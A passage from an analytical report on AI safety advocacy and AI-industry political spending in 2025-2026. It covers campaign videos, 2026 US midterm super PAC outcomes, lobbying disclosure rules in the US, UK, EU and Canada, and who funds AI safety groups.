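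According to Andrea Miotti, ControlAI has worked with online creators on 14 videos, and those creators have more than 20 million subscribers in total. That figure is an upper limit on their regular audience, since some people subscribe to several channels and many subscribers miss any given video. People who watch a video may also take no action, though a creator can link to the email tool beside it.

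Viewers should be able to tell whether a campaign paid for a video, because they may trust a favourite presenter more than an advert. Miotti calls the videos collaborations and doesn't give the terms, so his figures don't show how many were paid for or what their audiences were told. American broadcasters must identify whoever pays for an advert. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, but American consumer protection rules on paid endorsements were written for products, and it is less clear how they apply to a video about public policy. A campaign that wants the public to distrust the AI industry's hidden money would be wise to put its own name on every video it pays for.

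Warnings like these can raise concern, at least briefly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people were shown news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, although reading one headline is different from years of campaigning. Participants remained much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, which supports PauseAI's decision to lead its 2026 campaign with jobs.

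### Campaigns, events and public opinion

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Both of that year's open letters were published in between, but OpenAI also released GPT-4 and millions of people used ChatGPT for the first time. The surveys can't show how much each contributed. The new products are more likely to be the main cause, because far more people used a chatbot than read an open letter.

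In 2025 the figure was 50%. The campaigns founded in 2023 had by then spent two years marching, advertising and writing to legislators, with no visible effect on this measure. They may have stopped concern from fading as chatbots became familiar, or changed how strongly some people felt, which a question about concern and excitement doesn't measure.

Wiblin thinks strength of feeling matters most. He writes that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet see the issue as extremely important. He expects further AI incidents to cause sudden jumps in concern. He also thinks opinion has shifted partly because people have been willing to talk to their friends about AI, and he urges readers to do this more. Wiblin is an advocate, and his article offers no way to separate the effect of those conversations from that of the news.

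A campaign could measure its effect by advertising in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, then polling both. National events would affect both groups of cities equally, so any difference would be due to the adverts. The anti-Brexit group's experiment shows that campaigners can run such a test during a political fight.

PauseAI's leaders don't expect to change public opinion on their own. They think a shock will suddenly make millions of people care, and that only an existing organisation can turn that concern into pressure on governments. By June 2026 they had used their rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Volunteers said the briefing helped them explain the news to people they knew. The Hugging Face attack a month later was much closer to the shock PauseAI had been preparing for, and within ten weeks members of both Parliament and Congress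 had introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

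## Spending on elections

The bills to ban superintelligence, like the milder state laws before them, needed legislators willing to sponsor them. In August 2025 some of the AI industry's investors and executives set out to make sponsoring such legislation dangerous to a political career by launching Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

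Their model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raises an enormous sum, spends it against candidates who want tougher rules, and gives to allies and potential allies in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the group's influence in Congress came from legislators' fear of it.

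Lobbying may persuade a senator that a bill is right, but it does little to ease her fear of several million dollars of hostile adverts, because it can't protect her from them. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, began giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when he thought crypto money had swayed most candidates' positions on regulation.

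### Backing allies in both parties

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart launched Public First a few months after Leading the Future, to spend on the opposing side. Its 501(c)(4), Public First Action, raises money and passes some of it to super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Carson leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and Stewart leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed. A third committee, Public First PAC, can support either party. By the end of June 2026, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its largest known donor is Anthropic, and the group doesn't have to name the others.

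Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Separate committees let a network appeal to each party's voters with different messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another advert called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior", and neither phrase was about AI.

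Early in 2026, Public First asked candidates to state their positions on AI, hoping to make it a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth argued that a fight between two large super PACs would draw attention to AI and make people more likely to base their votes on it. Politicians would then have to listen more to voters, who favour regulation, and less to donors. This is plausible, but if the adverts are about something else, the attention has to come from news coverage.

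The case for supporting both parties is based on the Senate's rules. Leading the Future points out that AI regulation will need 60 votes there. Hashim (2026) estimates in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats may hold 56 seats after the November elections, so a safety bill would still need some Republican votes.

### Punishing candidates who take AI money

Two newer super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrate on defeating the industry's allies. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies and on two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. By October its super PAC and its 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the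 Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it announced $4 million of spending in October.

Guardrails Alliance opposed candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, whatever their party. Its first general-election adverts, which cost $1.2 million, opposed the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It also opposed two other Republicans, Senator Jon Husted in Ohio and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates, all Republicans.

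Some Democrats complained that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI. This objection would be serious in a marginal seat, but it was weak in Gomez's case because his opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, was a democratic socialist.

Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, said the elections would test whether candidates who take AI money and oppose real regulation lose, and whether people clearly understand that money as a central reason. This strategy depends less on whether the explanation is true than on whether legislators believe it. The same was true of Fairshake's boast about Brown in 2024. Groups on every side therefore have a motive to exaggerate the effect of their spending.

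Brockman, a major donor to Leading the Future, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The gift was about 20 times what Guardrails Alliance spent on its first general-election adverts. Guardrails Alliance had helped to rally technology workers, but Hashim and Irwin think their own newsletter's reporting also fuelled the revolt.

### The New York primary

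The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for the 12th District, a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the year. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

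A primary is a better test of money's effect than a general election, because all the candidates belong to the same party and a national swing can't decide the result. In this one, Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and lost. But Leading the Future gained little on policy. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in the autumn Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future may still have frightened other state legislators, who now know that sponsoring an AI law can bring an $8 million campaign against them.

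Bores accounted for $21.3 million, or 42%, of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, by Sledge's count. They were much more cautious afterwards, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Although the group was founded to discourage regulation, $200,000 of its money supported Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-author of the AI Kill Switch Act who wanted the government to be able to shut models down.

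### Counting the money

Published totals for the 2026 elections range from $48 million to $180 million because they count different things. The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

| Total | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs on both sides, to 6 November |
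| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, cited by Sataua | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $48 million | Curi | Spending by safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |
| Over $63 million | Public First | Its own spending, by its own account |
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits on both sides |

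Gage's total consists of $44.4 million from the safety side and $27.9 million from the industry side. The industry figure looks low, because three weeks earlier Hashim and Irwin had counted $28.4 million from Leading the Future and its affiliates. A fuller count would narrow the gap between the two sides.

Curi's $48 million total ends earlier than the $44.4 million total but is larger because it includes donations by individuals such as AI researchers. Public First's own figure exceeds the independent expenditures of all the groups on its side by almost $19 million, so it must include something else. For example, Public First gave $3 million to another super PAC in October to support Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. The rest could be running costs, spending on state races or advertising about issues.

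Leading the Future's accounts also have a gap. It had raised more than $140 million by October, according to Curi, but had spent only $28.4 million on candidates and had little more than $20 million left. Some donors may not have paid what they promised, and the group may have spent some of the money on things other than federal candidates. Super PACs' post-election reports were due on 3 December, after all these figures were compiled.

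### The results in November

Bloomberg reported in November that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First had won. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's in the general election. Husted was on both lists, so the two groups had 10 defeated targets between them.

Gage counts the defeats of Flint, Buckhout and Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, as Leading the Future's three competitive losses. The count omits three other candidates the network backed. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, won by five points, about the margin by which Graham lost, while Feely and Gomez both lost. Including them, the network's record is one win and five losses, which is still poor.

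The figures below come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI super PAC money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
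| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

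### Money or the Democratic wave

A candidate's party predicts these results better than spending does. Of the nine Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Nine of the ten candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th District, Public First backed a Republican who lost, even though it spent over three times as much as Leading the Future.

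Gomez's defeat is the hardest to attribute to the swing, since his opponent wasn't a Republican. The race was close enough to be undecided the morning after the election, so the adverts against him could have changed the result. But voters in a very Democratic district may also have wanted someone further to the left, and a single race is limited evidence.

In Ohio, the crypto industry spent more than $64 million to help Husted and oppose Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate, but Brown won. Tomorrow Together announced a total of $4 million for its six races. Since Husted lost despite the industry's $64 million, it is hard to believe that a small fraction of that sum caused his defeat.

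Many voters objected to data centres for reasons that required no view on superintelligence. They blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and trouble with water supplies, and resented the tax breaks their builders had received. Seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their own community, according to a Gallup poll cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, three times what the safety side's super PACs spent in total.

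South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money hurt the candidate who received it. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline" and presented her as more interested in data centres than in the cost of living. But Republicans also lost the Senate race in Texas, where White reports crypto money and no spending by AI groups, so the Republican in South Carolina might have lost even without the nickname.

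In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects and let people name several factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters cited corruption and the cost of living. Their article appeared in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which had good reason to claim a victory. Hashim also concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI probably mattered indirectly, through anger about the economy and a government that seemed to serve the rich.

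Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election had records favourable to the AI industry. The figure means little without a comparison to Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts. If the same share of them had also favoured the industry, the figure would not be evidence that views on AI affected the results.

### A fair test

Researchers could start by matching each targeted candidate with one whom no AI group had opposed. The two candidates should belong to the same party and have similar campaign budgets, district voting histories and disputes over data centres. Vote shares would be more useful than wins, because adverts can move votes without changing the winner. Suppose the targeted Republicans did eight points worse than in 2024 and the matched Republicans did seven points worse. The estimated effect of the money would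 then be one point, even if every target had lost.

Matching wouldn't correct for the way groups choose their targets. They rely partly on private polls, so they tend to pick candidates who are already in trouble. Choosing at random who sees the adverts, as in a test of their effect on public opinion, would remove this bias. Guardrails Alliance, for example, could show its digital and streaming adverts in randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a district, then compare the votes there with those in the other neighbourhoods. No group can afford to reach every voter often, so it would lose little by leaving some out.

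Such an experiment would measure the effect on voters, but Leading the Future and its opponents also want to influence the candidates who win. Confidence in the industry's money may have fallen. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network says it is committed to several elections and is looking ahead to 2028. To find out whether any of the spending changed legislators' behaviour, researchers would have to compare returning members' votes on AI bills from January with their earlier votes.

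## What lobbying registers show

In the United States, many of the lobbyists working for AI companies and for the campaigns must file public reports every three months. Britain requires much less, and ControlAI has held more than 160 meetings with politicians there without having to register as a lobbyist.

### Who must register in the United States

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who are paid to lobby the federal government. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), someone is a lobbyist for a client or employer if they:

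- make more than one lobbying contact, such as a call or email to a member of Congress, an aide or a senior official
- spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months, including research and preparation

The same person must meet both conditions to count as a lobbyist. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of two lawyers who work for the same client. One contacts officials but spends only 15% of her time on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time on it but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register, whatever the client pays. A campaign could stay off the register in much the same way by spreading its meetings with officials among many employees.

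Registration also depends on a spending test. An organisation with a lobbyist on its staff must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years. ControlAI's Washington staff have briefed so many congressional offices that they would almost certainly meet both tests. PauseAI's volunteers are unpaid, so they can visit their representatives as often as they like without registering.

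An organisation must register within 45 days and then report every quarter. It must list the subjects and bills it lobbied on, which agencies or chambers of Congress it contacted, and its lobbyists, with any senior federal or congressional posts they held in the previous 20 years. It also estimates what the lobbying cost, to the nearest $10,000. It doesn't have to name the legislators it contacted or say whether it supported or opposed a bill.

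Registered organisations and their lobbyists also report their federal political contributions twice a year. The rule doesn't cover state campaigns, so Encode's $10,000 gift to Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who introduced its bill, would not have to appear in these reports.

The Act leaves out most grassroots lobbying. In another of the Secretary and Clerk's examples, a company that wants a bypass built hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place adverts asking citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of the plan but not of placing the adverts. By the same rule, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would not have to report the fees for the adverts it ran against Lori Trahan's position on state AI laws.

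Charities, companies and trade associations can choose to report under the tax code's definition of lobbying instead. They must then include grassroots and state lobbying in their totals. Two groups that did the same work could therefore report very different sums, so a reader has to check which method each one used.

### Encode's report for spring 2025

Encode's report for April to June 2025 is short enough to go through in full. Encode AI (2025) filed it under the group's legal name, Encode AI Corporation, and listed itself as the client, which means that its own staff did the lobbying. Both lobbyists named in it, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, worked for Encode. They reported lobbying under four headings:

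| Heading | Bills and provisions | Lobbyists | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Annual defence bill: a programme on reliable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and policies on weapons of mass destruction in some military procurement | Gandhi and Billen | House, Senate and DARPA |
| Government issues | Budget bill: pre-emption of state technology laws, and grants for digital infrastructure | Gandhi | Senate |
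| Law enforcement | Take It Down Act: duties to remove child sexual exploitation images, and funding to carry them out | Gandhi | House |
| Science and technology | The budget bill's pre-emption of state AI laws, and the AI provisions of the Take It Down Act | Billen | House and Senate |

The budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The report shows that Encode lobbied the Senate about it, but not that Encode opposed it, which senators' offices it approached or how much of its money it spent on this issue.

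Encode reported total spending of $50,000 in its federal filing, so the actual figure was probably between $45,000 and $55,000. It used the ordinary method, which excludes state lobbying. The filing therefore omits New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in those same three months, and California's SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. Both laws matter more to Encode's record than anything in the filing.

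Encode listed no affiliated organisations, but others may still have helped pay for its lobbying. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that lobbyists must identify affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 to their lobbying in a quarter. Under the Secretary and Clerk's guidance, an organisation is affiliated only if it also helps to plan, supervise or control the lobbying, so Encode doesn't have to list a donor that only gives money.

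### Former officials and expired bills

Neither Gandhi nor Billen reported a previous federal post. The AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4), relies much more on people who used to work in Congress. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in April, listed six lobbyists, all former members or aides. In July, its next *Lobbying Report* (2026) added a seventh, former Republican congressman Drew Ferguson.

Another of the seven is Chris Stewart, who also leads the Republican arm of Public First. He was lobbying members of Congress while running a super PAC that spent on congressional elections. This is legal, and many industry lobbyists also raise money for candidates. But lobbying reports and election filings go to different offices, so a reader would have to recognise Stewart's name to connect the two.

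The network's declared subjects include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", but the bills it lobbies on are mostly modest. They deal with exports of advanced chips, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of AI incidents and money for the government's AI testing centre. Its choice of bills is closer to ARI's than to ControlAI's.

The lists of bills in lobbying reports can be unreliable, so using them to count how many groups lobbied on a bill could easily give the wrong answer. Allegiance Strategies (2025), a firm that lobbies for an AI safety and biosecurity non-profit called the American Security Fund, reported $30,000 of income for July to September 2025. It listed 23 bills and amendments, but 20 of them were from the previous Congress and had lapsed in January. The firm had probably carried forward an old list.

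The Secretary and Clerk review reports for accuracy but can't enforce the Act, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia.

### What the campaigns and companies spend

Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than any of the AI campaigns. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, about $900,000 less than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026), which puts its spending in the first quarter of 2025 at about $8 million. It spent another $5.8 million in the second quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025) and $5.8 million in the third (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025), bringing the total for those nine months to about $19.6 million.

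Anthropic reported spending $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI spent nearly $3 million that year, up from $1.76 million in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website.

The campaigns' figures cover different periods, so the amounts below can't simply be ranked. The Future of Life Institute's total comes from Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying filings, and ARI's comes from a report it filed itself (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). For the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the table uses its total 2023 spending as an upper limit on its lobbying spending.

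| Organisation | Federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $19.6 million | January to September 2025 |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | About $450,000 | All filings to March 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $230,000 | July to September 2024 |
| Encode | $50,000 | April to June 2025 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | At most $139,139 | 2023 |

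Comparisons within a single period are more reliable. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta spent more than 100 times as much on lobbying as Encode. In the third quarter of 2024, ARI spent $230,000, about half of OpenAI's quarterly average that year.

The companies have since increased their spending. Anthropic's rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

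AI companies can afford far more lobbyists than the non-profits, but some money also supports regulation, including Anthropic's gift to Public First. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The companies also lobby on many subjects other than AI safety. Meta's include privacy, digital taxes and trade. Anthropic's lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 partly concerned a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, its subjects included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The reports don't give the companies' positions or divide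 spending by subject, so nobody can tell from them how much the industry spent on opposing safety rules.

### Counting the same money twice

A group with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its total. The firms report the same money as income, so adding the two sets of reports counts it twice. In the Secretary and Clerk's example, a trade association spends $10,000 on lobbying by its own staff and $7,000 on an outside firm. The association reports $17,000, and adding the firm's report would bring the total to $24,000.

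ARI has its own lobbyists, and Neil Hill Global Strategies, a consultancy in Washington, has registered separately to lobby for it. The table uses only ARI's own reports, which should already include the firm's fees. The Future of Life Institute's figure is the amount the law firm Dentons reported earning from the institute, and it doesn't include any work by the institute's own employees.

Trade associations create the same problem on a larger scale. A company that files its own reports must include the share of its dues that an association spends on lobbying. An industry total that adds Meta's figure to those of its trade associations therefore counts some of Meta's money twice.

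### Why ControlAI isn't on the British register

Parliament created the Register of Consultant Lobbyists in 2014 to show whom lobbying firms work for. Consultants must register only if they are paid to communicate personally with a minister or a department's top civil servant on a client's behalf, and only if their business is registered for VAT, the British sales tax. They name their clients every quarter but don't have to disclose their fees, the ministers they contacted or what they asked for.

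ControlAI's staff don't have to register because they speak for their own employer, not for a client. Most of the politicians they meet are backbench MPs or peers, and the register doesn't cover contact with them. The exemption for in-house staff also applies to technology companies, so a Google employee can lobby a minister without registering, while a consultant whom Google pays to do the same must register.

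The register still gives some idea of how many lobbying firms the companies hire. Lgonza and a co-author found 12 AI organisations with registered consultants. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each had three firms, Google had two, and ControlAI had none.

Government departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject. MPs don't have to publish theirs. They must register outside earnings, gifts and hospitality above certain values, but not briefings in their offices. The public knows about Leticia García Martínez's 140 first briefings because she wrote about them. A company whose lobbyists briefed the same MPs could choose not to disclose it.

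### The 530 ministerial meetings

From October 2024 to December 2025, British ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Lgonza and a co-author compiled this count from government departments' lists of meetings. Their ties to ControlAI gave them an interest in showing that it faces powerful opposition.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the 530 meetings, or about five a week. None were with ControlAI. The post gives a ratio of 8.7 industry voices to one non-industry voice in the department's AI meetings, but it also lists 28 meetings with non-industry voices. Dividing 314 by 28 gives about 11 to one. The ratio may exclude some of the 314 meetings, but the post doesn't explain the difference.

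The comparison with ControlAI is misleading, as its authors partly acknowledge. It compares more than 50 organisations, which averaged about ten meetings each, with a single campaign. It also counts only meetings with ministers, which leaves out more than 150 of ControlAI's meetings, mostly with backbenchers and peers, and any meetings the companies held with MPs, special advisers or officials.

Ministers also have reasons besides regulation to meet technology companies, such as investment or government contracts. The short descriptions in the official lists seldom show what anyone asked for. The lists also cannot show whether ControlAI requested meetings that ministers refused.

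The post also reports that the department held 37 meetings with Google and its AI company DeepMind, more than the 28 it held with everyone outside the industry combined. This is more telling than the previous figure because it compares the same kind of meeting, at the same department, over the same period. It is good evidence that ministers heard much more from companies than from their critics, though it can't show how far this affected policy.

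### All-party groups

Campaigners can also work through all-party parliamentary groups, which are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject. These groups have no official power, but they hold meetings in Parliament and publish reports. Outside organisations often provide the groups' staff.

Parliament keeps a separate register of these groups. Each group must name its officers and any outside organisation that acts as its secretariat. It must also declare support, whether money or staff time, worth more than £1,500 from one source in a calendar year. A group that receives more than £12,500 in a year must publish its income and spending. Since 2024 the rules have barred foreign governments from providing or paying for a secretariat.

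Results UK, the anti-poverty charity in lgonza's comparison, runs secretariats for such groups, so its support for them must be declared if it exceeds a certain value. ControlAI mostly briefs politicians one at a time and has nothing similar to declare. Under these rules, a campaign that helps 20 MPs run a group is much more visible than one that visits the same 20 in their offices.

### Brussels and Ottawa

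The EU Transparency Register covers campaigns' and companies' own staff as well as consultants. It also covers attempts to influence the EU through public campaigns, which the American Act mostly doesn't cover. No law compels lobbyists to join, but unregistered lobbyists can't meet European commissioners or get a long-term pass to the European Parliament. Commissioners and members of the European Parliament have to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

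The Future of Life Institute, which lobbied on the AI Act, is on the EU's lobbying register. Companies on the register estimate their annual lobbying costs, while groups that don't represent commercial interests, like the institute, report their total budget and main sources of funding. The institute's budget also pays for research grants and work in the United States, so comparing it with Meta's lobbying costs would make the institute look like a much bigger lobbyist in Brussels than it is.

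Canada recently made its rules much stricter for small campaigns. Until January 2026, a non-profit or company had to register its own staff's lobbying only if that work took at least 32 hours in four weeks. The threshold is now eight hours (Ganguly, 2026, *When “Business as Usual” Becomes Lobbying*).

This change affects lobbyists like ControlAI's one employee in Canada, who met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or roughly ten every four weeks. If each meeting took an hour including preparation, that employee would have spent about ten hours lobbying every four weeks, which is above the new threshold but far below the old one.

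An organisation that registers in Canada must also report every month the meetings it has arranged with ministers, MPs and senators, and name the people it met. Canadians can therefore look up which MPs a registered campaign has lobbied, which nobody can do in Britain. Campaigns in Canada don't have to report how much they spent.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
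| Who registers | Organisations with a lobbyist and over $16,000 of lobbying a quarter; firms paid over $3,500 a quarter by a client | VAT-registered consultants who contact ministers or top civil servants for clients | Anyone who wants certain kinds of access | Consultants, and organisations whose staff lobby for at least eight hours in four weeks |
| A campaign's own staff | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
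| Money | Lobbying costs each quarter, to the nearest $10,000 | None | Annual lobbying costs for companies; whole budget for non-commercial groups | No lobbying costs |
| Meetings with legislators | Only the chamber contacted | Not published, except for ministers' meetings | Published by the legislators | Reported monthly, with names |
| Appeals to the public | Mostly excluded | Excluded | Covered | Listed as a lobbying method |

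## Who pays, and whether funders steer the campaigns

Encode's lobbying reports don't name its donors, but *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders. Such overlaps between funders are common in AI safety, and critics argue that a few wealthy people with a stake in Anthropic use the campaigns to serve their own interests.

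### The main sources of money

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In total, it has given more to other causes, such as global health, than to AI, and its AI grants have gone mainly to research. One recipient, Redwood Research, is funded by a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

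Tallinn reported that his donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024, not all of them for AI. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. Two of the biggest donors to AI safety were therefore early investors in a company that many of the campaigns want to restrain.

The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke currency that had suddenly become valuable. The institute's endowment that year was $665.8 million. With that reserve, it can fund other groups and has less need than they do to please donors every year.

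Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action early in 2026. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that it had given nothing more by 30 June. In November, Gage put the total at $40 million. Both figures can be right if Anthropic gave another $20 million after June.

Public First Action had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By the end of June, the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. Other donors must have supplied about three-quarters of the money, and the public doesn't know who most of them are.

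Employees of AI companies also give, and not always to the side their bosses favour. Curi names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, among the donors to candidates who want regulation, while OpenAI's president helped fund the opposing super PAC. Early in 2026, a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe gave between $1,000 and $100,000 each to Defending Our Values, Public First's Republican arm.

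Gifts from employees could soon become much larger. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI have listed their shares. Anthropic has since done so. The projection covers giving to all causes and depends on share prices holding up.

Small donors supply little of the total funding, but the Secure AI Project wants individual gifts of any size because having many donors would show that its support is broad.

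### Who gets little

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, has promised $10 million for reporting on AI by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). By comparison, PauseAI Global spent less than $600,000 in its first three years.

| Organisation | Main work | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Elections | Over $80 million raised | To June 2026 |
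| Redwood Research | Technical research | $36 million | One grant |
| Tarbell Center | Journalism | $10 million promised | To the end of 2027 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | $718,870 in revenue | Its first year |
| PauseAI Global | Protests and local groups | Under $600,000 spent | Three years to 2026 |
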